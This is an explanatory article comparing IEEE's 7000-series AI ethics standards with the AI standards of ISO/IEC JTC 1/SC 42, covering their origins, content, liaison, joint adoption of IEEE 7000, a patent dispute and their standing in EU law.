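# IEEE 7000 standards and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: overlap, cooperation and legal standing

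## Two standards bodies begin work on AI, 2016 to 2020

Two organisations write much-cited international standards on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the standards-writing arm of the engineers' professional body IEEE, started its 7000 series on ethical and social aspects of technology in 2016. SC 42, a subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), first met in 2018 and within a year was working on some of the same subjects, including algorithmic bias. Since then, governments have used the ISO and IEC documents more than IEEE's. The difference stems from how each body works, and at least one researcher expected it in 2019, when both AI programmes still consisted mostly of drafts.

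### What a standard is

The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defines a technical standard as a document that sets requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. ISO 668, for example, specifies the dimensions of shipping containers, and IEEE 802.11 describes how devices connect over Wi-Fi. Such standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them. But governments can adopt or adapt a standard into law, according to Brookings' *Small yards, big tents*, and much of the interest in AI standards comes from that possibility.

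Both bodies reserve the word "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so only some sentences in a standard bind the companies that adopt it. If a standard reads "the organisation shall record the results of each risk assessment", an auditor can ask for the records and fail a company that has none. If the same sentence has "should", a company without records can still claim to conform.

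ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document. An International Standard can contain requirements, but it may also consist wholly of guidance, as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management does. A Technical Specification can also contain requirements, and committees use it when a subject is too unsettled for a full standard. A Technical Report contains only information, such as a survey of methods or a collection of use cases, and nobody can conform to it. At IEEE, "standards" contain requirements, "recommended practices" contain recommendations, and "guides" describe options. For example, IEEE's list of its AI documents includes a 2010 standard on interfaces for diagnostic software and a 2014 guide to using it. IEEE puts a P for "project" in a document's number while drafting it, so the early literature refers to P7000 and not IEEE 7000.

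### Who takes part, who votes and who pays

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in the United Kingdom and SAC in China. Some are part of government and others are independent. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote on drafts, or as an observing member, which follows the work. A presentation by SC 42's chair, Diab (2019), lists 22 participating members in January 2019, including China, India, Russia and the United States, and 11 observers, including Singapore and the Netherlands. An engineer who wants to change an SC 42 text has to go through a national body, which nominates experts to the working groups and decides how the country votes.

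IEEE has no such layer. People join a working group directly, and either individuals or companies vote, depending on the project. The roster in IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* lists some members' affiliations as Alibaba, Huawei or a university, and several as "Self". A board of 18 to 26 voting members, all of whom must belong to IEEE and IEEE SA, oversees the working groups. According to IEEE SA's *The Standards Board (SASB)*, the board approves new projects, checks that each group has followed due process and kept a balance of interests, and gives final approval before publication.

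Both systems aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define, as quoted in *Recommendations on AI Standardization* (Farance, 2019), as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required, so a text can pass despite objections from a small minority, although a determined minority can delay it.

Both bodies rely on volunteer drafters, whose employers usually cover their time and travel, which favours large companies. National bodies pay dues to ISO and IEC, while IEEE charges for membership or for joining a ballot. ISO, IEC and IEEE sell most of their standards, with some exceptions in AI. IEEE later made many of its AI ethics standards free to read through a sponsored programme, and in April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free.

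### From Ethically Aligned Design to the P7000 projects

IEEE's work on AI ethics began with informal talks in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a presentation by a senior director of IEEE SA. In April 2016 IEEE publicly launched the discussion group that became the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. IEEE wanted to get past both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology.

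The initiative's two jobs were to write a long report called *Ethically Aligned Design* and to suggest standards. It could not create standards itself because only IEEE SA can do that, according to Standards University, an IEEE education site.

More than 100 experts wrote the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE released in December 2016 under a Creative Commons licence as a request for comments. Its eight sections covered subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons, and listed more than eighty "issues" with candidate recommendations. Readers sent over two hundred pages of comments. For the second version, the group grew to more than 250 people, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and the text grew to cover more than 120 issues. By the time a further edition was due in March 2019, over 850 people were involved, according to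 Horizon's *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias*.

The first standards project came before *Ethically Aligned Design*, the report usually said to have produced the standards. IEEE announced the project, P7000, on 20 September 2016, three months before the first version of the report appeared. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016) describes P7000 as the first project that the Global Initiative had recommended. Its purpose was to set out a process for engineers to deal with ethical concerns from the start of a design. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was one of its lead developers. Largely the same people wrote the report and proposed the standards, so the two developed together. In December 2016 IEEE named *Ethically Aligned Design* as the basis for further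 proposals.

By the second version, IEEE had approved eleven projects, P7000 to P7010, covering subjects such as transparency, privacy, bias, data about children and employees, and systems that fail safely. Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* reports, with a hedge, that P7000 was IEEE's first standard to deal directly with applied ethical methods. IEEE therefore had little experience with the subject, despite its large head start.

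### JTC 1 creates SC 42

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee for information technology, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), in 1987. At its 32nd plenary meeting, in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 passed a resolution creating SC 42 and appointing Wael Diab as its chair. SC 42's scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". It is tasked with leading JTC 1's work on AI and guiding other ISO and IEC committees that write standards for AI applications.

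The new subcommittee still needed approval from the boards that oversee technical work at ISO and IEC, and ISO's board excluded "societal concerns" from the programme. At SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing on 18 to 20 April 2018, the delegates passed a resolution asking ISO to lift the exclusion. They acknowledged that the term was very broad and that only some of its meanings fell within JTC 1's remit, according to the committee history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO's board agreed to lift the exclusion. IEC's original approval had already included societal concerns, according to a footnote in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The boards completed the founding of SC 42 in May 2018.

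This resolution allowed SC 42 to work on ethics, where IEEE had been working for two years. At its second meeting, in October 2018 in California, SC 42 started a technical report on bias in AI systems. IEEE already had P7003, on algorithmic bias. SC 42 also started reports on trustworthiness and on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they hold up when their inputs change. It gave societal concerns to its working groups on trustworthiness and on use cases rather than creating a separate group for ethics. In April 2019, in Dublin, it approved ISO/IEC TR 24368, an overview of ethical and societal concerns with a Swedish editor. All of these were Technical Reports. SC 42 began by describing the field, whereas several of the IEEE groups were trying to write procedures that an engineer could follow.

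The two programmes also shared some people and contacts. Diab, who chaired SC 42, had a long record at IEEE. ITU's *Wael William Diab*, a profile from his time at the chipmaker Broadcom, lists him as vice-chair of the IEEE group for Ethernet, a member of the IEEE-SA Standards Board and vice-chair of its Corporate Advisory Group. These posts predate SC 42, so they show that he had experience within IEEE, but not that he held office in both bodies at once.

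*Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) compares what proposals from the OECD, the EU and IEEE cover and how they use normative language. David Filip, who led SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, was a co-author. In October 2019, Di Maio mentioned on a mailing list a plan for SC 42 to add entries to a database of AI ethics standards run by OCEANIS, a forum that IEEE had launched.

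### What observers expected

Much of the early commentary was about rivalry between countries. Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules for AI* (2019) presented AI standards as a contest in which China had been moving for over a year and the United States was now responding. The most detailed account of the Beijing meeting comes from Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*. People familiar with the process told them that countries had fought hard over the secretariat, which guides the daily work. It went to ANSI. Ding and colleagues saw the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, and of Diab, by then a senior director at Huawei, as chair, as "a consolation of sorts" for China. (SC 42's own records list Diab under the United States.)

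They worried that the wider scope would cause serious disagreement among the member countries over social and ethical questions. They also feared that, if Chinese officials succeeded in shaping these broader standards, government-driven technical organisations would gain influence at the expense of the independent civil society groups that inform the debate in North America and Europe. They noted that no major group of that kind had helped to write the Chinese white paper on AI standards, which a large delegation presented in Beijing.

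*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) later offered an explanation of when such disagreement arises. According to the study, technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. The study attributes this difference to who the members are, what issues they take up and what strategic "games" they play in each type of organisation, but describes its evidence as preliminary. SC 42 does not fit neatly into either category, since technical experts draft its texts but national bodies vote on them, and from 2018 its issues included ethics. If the theory is right, cooperation there should have become harder as the subject moved from terminology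 to values. The committee began with a purely descriptive report on ethics, which fits the theory, although new committees often begin with descriptive reports anyway.

Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the two bodies in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He sorted standards by what makes people follow them. Companies mostly follow what he called network standards without enforcement, because they benefit from doing so. Phone manufacturers, for example, use a common protocol because a phone is more useful if it can call other phones. What he called enforced standards, such as pollution standards, place a burden on a company for the benefit of outsiders. A company gains by ignoring such a standard, so someone has to enforce it through regulation, contracts or certification.

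When he listed the AI projects under way in January 2019, IEEE was clearly ahead, with fourteen P7000 projects and a new ethics certification programme. For SC 42 he listed only two draft standards, on terminology and on a framework for machine learning, along with three technical reports in preparation. Even so, Cihon judged SC 42 "likely the more impactful venue for long-term engagement". His main reason was that more mechanisms existed to spread its standards:

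- World Trade Organization (WTO) rules oblige member states to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. IEEE had declared only in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for such standards, and nobody had tested the claim.
- Cihon found government regulations that made ISO standards mandatory, and a similar search found none for IEEE standards.
- ISO had a record with enforced standards. In 2017 companies held more than 360,000 certificates for its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, across 171 countries, and certification could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. IEEE had nothing comparable.
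- States have more influence over ISO and IEC standards, and in the past their involvement had made enforced standards more effective.

These arguments vary in strength. The WTO rules cover products and closely related processes, scholars disagree about whether they apply to purely digital goods, and few disputes under them had been resolved, as Cihon himself wrote. A search that finds no IEEE mandates may also have missed some. The two bodies were also less distinct than the comparison suggests. Cihon reports that procurement requirements were common for both, and one of his examples is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a systems engineering standard that is used by the US Department of Defense and carries all three organizations' names.

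The argument about experience seems more solid, and Cihon's list gives it more support than he did. All five projects he categorised as "enforced" were IEEE's: the certification programme and the projects on fail-safe design, children's data, employee data and "nudging". IEEE was attempting the type of standard that most needs outside enforcement, but had the fewest means of getting it. Cihon was wary of the certification programme for this reason. The programme was also open only to paying member organisations, unlike the rest of the series.

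He also complained that SC 42 was mostly concerned with making markets work and IEEE with ethics, and that neither was writing rules for safety in basic AI research, partly because the leading AI laboratories had stayed away. He suggested that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members included several of the laboratories, join the committees' work as a liaison, which could contribute but not vote. SC 42 had already decided in Beijing to approach the Partnership, and established the liaison in October 2019.

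At the same meeting, in Tokyo, SC 42 set up an advisory group to look into a management system standard for AI. Such standards, like ISO 14001, set requirements for how an organisation runs its policies and controls, and auditors can certify companies against them. In April 2020 the committee approved a study of the case for the AI standard, and in October it approved the plan for the project, numbered ISO/IEC 42001.

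## What the overlapping standards require, 2020 to 2023

IEEE published its main texts first: IEEE 7010, a recommended practice on human well-being, in March 2020, and IEEE 7000 in September 2021. SC 42 published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022 and its guidance on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, in February 2023. The two programmes cover many of the same subjects, but IEEE 7000 sets out a procedure for a team designing one product, while ISO/IEC 23894 advises an organisation on managing the risks of all the AI it makes or uses.

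In a hypothetical example, a software firm is designing a system to score CVs for a supermarket chain and plans to train it on ten years of the chain's hiring decisions.

### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE 7000 covers a product's life from the first concept to the end of development, and a company can combine it with any development method. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) divide the work into five processes, each with a purpose, outcomes, tasks, inputs and outputs. The firm in the example might go through them like this:

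1. Concept of operations and context exploration. The team describes how the product will work and in what setting. The firm notes that some vacancies attract 2,000 applications and that recruiters will read only the 100 with the highest scores, so a low score amounts to a rejection. It also lists the people the system affects, including applicants who may never learn that software scored them.
2. Ethical values elicitation and prioritization. The team asks these stakeholders what matters to them and ranks the answers. Annexes to the standard list typical values and apply ethical theories to the search for more. Parents returning to work fear a penalty for gaps in their careers, recruiters want reasons for each score, and the chain wants speed. Management ranks fairness first, transparency next and speed last.
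3. Ethical requirements definition. The team turns the values into requirements that engineers can test. Under fairness, the firm writes that a career gap for childcare shall not lower an applicant's score.
4. Ethical risk-based design. The team looks for ways in which the product could break the requirements, and designs controls against them. Deleting the gap from the data is not enough here, because the model could work it out from employment dates. The firm replaces the dates with total years of experience, then compares the scores of paired CVs that differ only in the gap.
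5. Transparency management. The team tells stakeholders about the risks and what it has done about them. Applicants get a plain account of how the scoring works, and recruiters get a list of its known limits.

The resulting records let an outsider trace the missing date field back to the requirement, then to the value of fairness, and finally to the parents who raised the problem. In *AI Watch*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) found conformity easy to verify because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail.

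A conforming product can still be unfair, because IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values to the company. Companies must put legal requirements first and consider the values of the culture where the system will run. But if management had ranked speed first and stayed within the law, the firm could have conformed with a worse product. The process also covers mainly the early stages. If the chain expanded into a new city two years after launch and the scores were unreliable for applicants there, little in IEEE 7000 would lead the firm to notice. The standard also doesn't go into much detail on risks from training data, which matter here because the chain's own recruiters may have marked down parents for years.

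The British committee for software and systems engineering raised other doubts in the national foreword to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), the UK edition of IEEE 7000. It questioned whether the standard was useful on its own, since ethics is hard to separate from the rest of system design and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 already covers a system's whole life. The committee urged caution because the standard had not been widely used internationally, and complained that it had been unable to submit technical comments. An annex to IEEE 7000 partly addresses the concern about using the standard on its own by relating its processes to those of 15288. The JRC was more positive about the standard's use, describing it as mature and already in practical use. Both assessments may be right, but neither gives a number of users.

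### Shared terms and guidance on risk

ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms for subjects such as data, machine learning and trustworthiness, and describes the stages of an AI system's life from inception to retirement. It contains no procedure. The contents list in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO/IEC 22989* (2023), the Slovak edition, also includes a set of roles. In the example, the software firm would be an AI producer, the supermarket chain an AI customer and each applicant an AI subject. According to the introduction, the committee does not intend words such as "learning" and "understanding" to anthropomorphise machines.

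A vocabulary standard has no meaningful requirements to conform to, but later SC 42 documents take their definitions from this one, so a company that uses several of them finds the same terms in each. IEEE 7000 has about eight pages of its own definitions. Its annex on related processes connects it to standards on systems and software engineering, which are the responsibility of SC 7, another JTC 1 subcommittee, and not to SC 42's work.

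ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, to AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition, follows the clauses of ISO 31000 one by one. Under many of them it states only that the older guidance applies, so a company needs both documents. It adds advice specific to AI for five of the eight principles in ISO 31000. Under "inclusive", for example, organisations should seek dialogue with diverse internal and external groups, and under "dynamic" they should allow for systems that keep changing after release.

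The two bodies also start from different ideas. IEEE 7000 begins with the values of the people a product affects. In ISO 31000, "risk" means a deviation from an organisation's objectives, for better or worse. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 says that in other international standards, such as those on safety, risk covers only possible harm, and that this difference in meaning often causes confusion.

Under 23894, the firm first lists the AI it develops or uses, including the CV scorer and a chatbot that its staff have adopted. It then describes the scorer's context: discrimination law, the ownership of the old CVs, the promises in its contract with the chain, and the chance that recruiters will lose the skill of reading applications. It decides how much risk it will accept. To identify risks, it can use the annexes. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists their eleven objectives, such as fairness and privacy,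 and seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation and a lack of transparency.

The firm might record in its register that the model is likely to repeat past recruiters' bias against parents, which would be serious for applicants and could lead to a lawsuit. It then chooses a treatment, such as retraining the model, having people review a sample of the rejections, or accepting the risk and recording why. The firm reviews the register every quarter, so it has a fair chance of catching the problem in the new city.

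The firm ends up without a design requirement. It has a register, a treatment plan and a review cycle, but no rule about career gaps that an engineer must meet and no record linking the parents' complaint to the date field. It may never have heard the complaint, because 23894 only recommends talking to applicants. Soler Garrido and colleagues made the same criticism in general terms, saying that the standard is mostly informative and deals more with risks to organisations than with the development of a particular product. That is slightly harsh, since the guidance repeatedly mentions effects on fairness, privacy and human rights. But the organisation weighs those effects against its own objectives and appetite for risk.

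A firm could sensibly use IEEE 7000 to design the scorer and ISO/IEC 23894 to monitor it afterwards. It would still have to decide for itself how large a difference between the paired CVs' scores is too large.

### Bias

More specialised documents cover how to measure such differences. SC 42's ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) covers "measurement techniques and methods for assessing bias" at every stage of a system's life, according to the scope in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TR 24027* (2025). It has no requirements because it is a Technical Report. ISO/IEC TS 12791 builds on it with techniques for treating bias. ISO/IEC (2024) arranges these in order, starting with identifying stakeholders and checking data sources, then testing the data and the running model, and ending with the system's disposal.

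TS 12791 applies only to classification and regression, which means sorting cases into categories or predicting a number. It covers a system that scores CVs, but not a chatbot that summarises them for recruiters. IEEE 7003 has a wider scope, which includes rule-based and statistical systems. It also covers organisational matters such as the team's skills and who is accountable for the results.

SC 42 classifies biases by where they come from (people, data or engineering decisions), while IEEE classifies them by how they arise, for example by omission or skew. If the supermarket chain hired few older workers in the past, SC 42's scheme would lead the firm to the training data, and IEEE's would lead it to check who is missing. Soler Garrido and colleagues considered both useful, SC 42's for helping a developer see which biases to look for at a given stage of the work and IEEE's as a checklist.

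Both bodies use "bias" as a neutral technical term, since a system that scores CVs has to treat some applicants differently from others. SC 42 calls the bias that needs fixing "unwanted", while IEEE calls it "unjustified" or "inappropriate". Suppose a retail chain's system favours applicants who can work nights, and fewer women than men can. The chain may want that preference, so the word "unwanted" leaves open whose wishes count. Under IEEE's wording, the chain would need a reason for the preference, such as stores that stay open all night. Accordingly, the IEEE draft that the JRC reviewed required a justification for the chosen measures of bias and for any bias that remained, but it gave little guidance on how to tell justified bias from unjustified. In practice the two terms may lead to similar decisions, because both bodies are trying to prevent the same harmful results. A company that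 claims to follow both bodies' standards still has to explain which test it applied.

### Transparency

IEEE 7001 rests on the principle that it should always be possible to find out why and how an autonomous system made a decision. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as lay users, expert users and accident investigators. The lower levels call for documentation and interactive training material, and the higher ones for explanations of individual decisions, in some cases in ordinary language. If a recruiter at the chain asked why one applicant came 212th, a system at a high level would have to provide an explanation.

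The standard does not specify how to produce the answer. ISO/IEC TS 6254 is useful mainly for this, as it catalogues methods for explaining what a machine learning model does, sorted by the kind of explanation and the audience's needs. But according to the draft, it is "still an open research question" whether the explanations from some methods reflect how the system reached its decision. The recruiter could get a fluent reason for the 212th place that has little to do with the real one. Soler Garrido and colleagues criticised the draft for not comparing how mature its methods were, and warned that explanations can make people more inclined to trust a machine when they should not. They considered the methods more useful to developers, who can use them to find faults in a model.

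ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of transparency that gives companies common headings for information about a system. The JRC thought it might fill a gap in the draft of IEEE 7001, which covered explanations of a system's behaviour better than the facts a buyer needs in the instructions. For the chain, those facts would include the scorer's intended purpose, accuracy and known limits.

None of these texts had much on control, meaning a person's ability to stop or overrule the system. SC 42 was preparing a separate specification on control, ISO/IEC TS 8200.

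### The Joint Research Centre's scores

The JRC published its study in January 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, a law that sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment. The study reviewed eight IEEE documents: the four discussed here, a draft on evaluating deep learning, and three sets of certification criteria. Two experts read each document independently and filled in a questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. For each relevant requirement in the proposed Act, they scored the document from 0 to 1, roughly the breadth of its coverage multiplied by the depth. A different group of experts then compared the three most relevant standards with SC 42's work.

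| Requirement in the proposed AI Act | IEEE 7000 | Draft P7001 | Draft P7003 | IEEE 7010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |
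| Quality management system | – | – | – | 0.12 |

A dash marks a requirement on which the experts did not score the document, usually because it had little to offer there.

P7001 received the highest score, 0.75, for record-keeping. The draft gave practical detail on logging inputs, outputs and decisions with timestamps, and the JRC had found no other standard that did this specifically for AI. Although P7001 is entirely about transparency, it scored only 0.22 on the Act's transparency article, lower than IEEE 7000, because the Act requires specific items in the instructions for use and the draft covered few of them.

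P7003 scored well on data because it gave practical advice on unrepresentative datasets and on proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a career gap can stand in for sex. IEEE 7010 scored worst of the four. It uses surveys and statistical indicators to measure well-being, which suits studying the effects of AI on a population. Applied to the CV scorer, it might show after some years that parents in a region were finding less work, but it would be unlikely to identify the fault in the product.

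The main criticisms of IEEE 7000 were that it is neutral about values and focuses on early design. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights and requires risk management for as long as the product is in use, so the JRC wanted European standardisers to build in those priorities and cover the later stages.

The scores are expert judgements, and Soler Garrido and colleagues advised readers not to rely on them alone. The underlying ratings also look coarse. Ten of the thirteen numbers in the table match the rounded product of two ratings in steps of a quarter (0.75 × 0.75 gives 0.56), so a gap of a few hundredths probably means nothing. Equal scores can also have different reasons behind them. P7003 received 0.56 for dealing thoroughly with a single kind of risk, while IEEE 7000 received it for a general process that stops early.

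A bigger limitation is that the JRC did not score the ISO/IEC documents in this study and compared them only in words. An earlier JRC study, Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Watch*, analysed texts from SC 42 and the European telecommunications body ETSI in depth, but it used a different index and left IEEE's texts for later. ISO/IEC 23894 therefore has no score comparable to the 0.56 for IEEE 7000.

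Several of the texts also now have final versions. The JRC read a draft of P7001 from October 2021, and *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) lists the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021. The paper does not list 7003, which IEEE approved only in 2024, so its score of 0.60 applies to a draft at least two years older than the standard. ISO and IEC published TS 6254 and 12792 in 2025.

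TS 12791 changed the most. The JRC saw "little more than an outline", but the version ISO and IEC published in October 2024 has a full set of techniques for each stage of a system's life. According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024), the project was meant to fill a gap, because no international standard defined the "appropriate steps" for treating unwanted bias. The introduction to the final ballot draft from ISO/IEC (2024) still included that phrase, but the published text omits the word "appropriate".

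The JRC urged European standardisers to use IEEE's work on bias, record-keeping and ethical design. But it expected most of the international material for the AI Act to come from ISO and IEC, partly because their work was relevant and partly because their existing agreements with their European counterparts made adoption easy.

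## Liaison, joint adoption and legal recognition, 2022 to 2025

The agreements the JRC had in mind connect the European standards bodies to ISO and IEC, and IEEE is not a party to them. But IEEE had its own liaison with SC 42, which let it comment on the committee's drafts, and a Partner Standards Development Organization (PSDO) agreement, which let ISO adopt finished IEEE standards or develop standards jointly with IEEE. IEEE 7000 became an ISO/IEC standard under the PSDO agreement in 2022. By 2025 the agreement had stopped working for some of IEEE's networking standards, which caused problems for Wi-Fi manufacturers in Europe.

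### The liaison with SC 42

According to ISO, Category A liaisons "make an effective contribution" to the work of a whole committee, Category B liaisons only follow the work, and Category C liaisons contribute to a single working group. IEEE has 33 Category A liaisons with ISO committees, including SC 7 and SC 42. In SC 42, IEEE can read the committee's documents, send people to meetings and comment on drafts, but it cannot vote. If IEEE thought a draft on bias contradicted P7003, for example, it could object, but the national bodies would decide whether to change the draft.

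JTC 1 wanted this liaison from the start. The form it used to found SC 42, which IEC (2017) circulated to its board for approval, lists IEEE first among the organisations the new committee should work with. JTC 1's secretary also wrote on the form that, to the best of the committee's knowledge, nobody was developing anything that would overlap with SC 42's work. But IEEE had announced P7000 thirteen months earlier, and the form recommended "societal concerns" as a topic for SC 42.

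IEEE's Category A liaison with SC 42 lapsed between March 2019 and September 2020 and returned between September 2021 and January 2023. Diab (2019) listed IEEE as an approved Category A liaison and named the officers on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence*, a January presentation, and did so again in March. By September 2020 IEEE was no longer listed. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) names eight Category A organisations, including the OECD and the Partnership on AI, but not IEEE. IEEE is also missing from an archived ISO page of December 2020 and from ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021), dated 27 September. In January 2023 Soler Garrido and colleagues welcomed the "re-establishment" of the liaison, and ISO now lists IEEE among 26 Category A organisations.

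Neither SC 42's plans nor the JRC explains why, and the cause may simply have been a missed renewal. The 2020 plan mentions a concern about other bodies "with potential to duplicate SC 42's work despite our committee's head start". It doesn't name IEEE, which had started two years before SC 42, and it proposes more liaison in response.

During the gap, SC 42 moved its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, to the stage at which national bodies comment on a full draft, and prepared the first committee draft of ISO/IEC 42001. IEEE had no official way to comment on either, though its volunteers could still take part through their national bodies. Some people worked in both IEEE and SC 42. Victoria Hailey, for instance, belonged to the working group that wrote IEEE 7000 and was SC 42's liaison officer to ISO's committee on the governance of organisations.

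### IEEE 7000 becomes ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000

Most ISO and IEC standards start as a proposal and go through several drafts, and national bodies comment on each one. ISO/IEC 23894 took about four years to go from project approval to publication. The PSDO agreement has a fast track that skips nearly all of these stages. IEEE submits a finished standard, and the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on it as a final draft.

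The vote on IEEE 7000 ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022, according to the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). ISO and IEC published the standard in November as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. National bodies can accept or reject a final draft but can no longer rewrite it, which probably explains why the British committee complained that it could not submit technical comments.

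The vote took place in SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering, not SC 42. SC 7 was the natural choice because IEEE's own systems and software engineering committee had developed the standard, and SC 7 already shared other standards with IEEE, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. The new number places IEEE 7000 in SC 7's series on system life cycle management. But because the standard did not go through SC 42, nobody had to reconcile it with the vocabulary and risk guidance that SC 42 was completing at the same time.

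IEEE kept the copyright, and the final draft reproduces the text of IEEE's 2021 edition unchanged, including its disclaimers, behind a new cover and foreword. The new pages look hurried. A note marks the French title as missing, and the foreword credits the standard to "the LAN/MAN of the IEEE Computer Society", which is the committee for computer networks. That committee had supplied many earlier joint standards, so someone probably reused an old foreword.

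After the vote, national bodies could adopt IEEE 7000 as their own standard, as BSI did, and European standards could cite it. Before the adoption was complete, Soler Garrido and colleagues had counted it in IEEE 7000's favour because it would make a later European adoption easier. The vote did not by itself make IEEE 7000 a European standard or give companies new legal protection. The standard still carries a disclaimer that complying with an IEEE standard does not amount to complying with the law.

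IEEE keeps its original edition active alongside the joint one and offers the original as a free PDF (IEEE, 2021). A company can therefore work from the free edition and cite the joint edition's number to a customer or regulator who prefers ISO standards.

### Patents and the fast track

Wi-Fi standards had used the same route for years, until a patent dispute disrupted it. Some standards require patented technology, so standards bodies ask patent holders to promise in writing to license it on reasonable terms. If a holder declines, IEEE records a "negative letter of assurance". Companies can still use the standard, but they do not know what the licence will cost or whether the holder will sue them.

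In 2015 IEEE changed its patent policy. The new rules limited when a patent holder could ask a court to ban a product and recommended ways to calculate a reasonable royalty. Several patent holders responded with letters declining to commit to the new terms, mostly for Wi-Fi.

Defenders of the policy, many of them device manufacturers, argued that without it, the owner of one of the thousands of patented inventions in a phone could threaten to block sales of the phone and demand far more than the invention was worth. The US Department of Justice accepted in 2015 that the policy might help competition and declined to challenge it, but later became more critical. Opponents replied that manufacturers could now use inventions first and put off paying for them, which would discourage companies from contributing their best research to standards. A commentary on JD Supra (2023), a legal analysis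 site, argues that the policy benefited only "Big Tech" and harmed innovation. Both sides had a financial interest, since manufacturers pay royalties to patent holders.

The refusals became a problem for ISO because it also requires assurances from patent holders. JD Supra reports that JTC 1 approved two resolutions on the subject at a plenary in Vienna on 24 March 2023, and that these prevent IEEE standards with negative letters from becoming ISO standards, but both claims seem to be wrong.

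The resolutions probably came from SC 6, JTC 1's subcommittee for telecommunications. JTC 1 held its own spring plenary in Italy in May, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *8-12 May 2023, Paestum, Italy* (2023). ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 6 Business Plan 2023* (2023) records that SC 6 met in March, and one of the resolutions refers to confusion "among SC 6 members". ITU's *Executive Summary* (2023) also places an ITU group that works on some of SC 6's subjects in Vienna that week. If SC 6 did pass the resolutions, they expressed only its view and did not bind the rest of JTC 1, including SC 7 and SC 42.

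One of the two requests was for a report on the state of the problem. The other asked ISO's central secretariat to consider two points while revising the PSDO agreement: IEEE should tell ISO about negative letters before a vote begins, and standards with such letters should not enter the fast track. Neither request amounted to a ban. In an email to IEEE's networking committee, *Submission of IEEE Standards to ISO for Adoption*, Haasz, a manager at IEEE SA, describes a milder procedure. IEEE may still submit these standards but should inform ISO, which then asks the patent holders for assurances itself. Without those assurances, adoption is "not likely to proceed", so if the patent holders keep refusing, the outcome is much the same as under a ban.

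JD Supra also reports that ANSI refused in 2019 to approve two IEEE Wi-Fi standards as American National Standards. It says IEEE gave up that status for most of its standards to avoid further humiliation, but it dates this to June 2018, before the refusal, so the motive is doubtful. IEEE revised its rules on injunctions and royalties at the start of 2023, and even this critical article described the change as a partial return to the pre-2015 policy.

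None of these accounts mentions a 7000-series standard, and the vote on IEEE 7000 had ended five months before the resolutions. A procedure for asking people about their values also contains little that could be patented. Disruption to the PSDO agreement itself was a greater risk to the series, because IEEE would need the same fast track for any other 7000 standard it wanted ISO and IEC to adopt quickly.

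### The EU's list of international bodies

EU law treats ISO/IEC and IEEE documents differently. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standardisation, defines an international standard as one adopted by an international standardisation body, and names ISO, IEC and ITU as those bodies. It also names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the European organisations that can write harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests to support a law. IEEE is on neither list. The regulation lets the Commission approve technical specifications from other organisations for use in public purchasing of information technology, but this approval does not make them harmonised standards.

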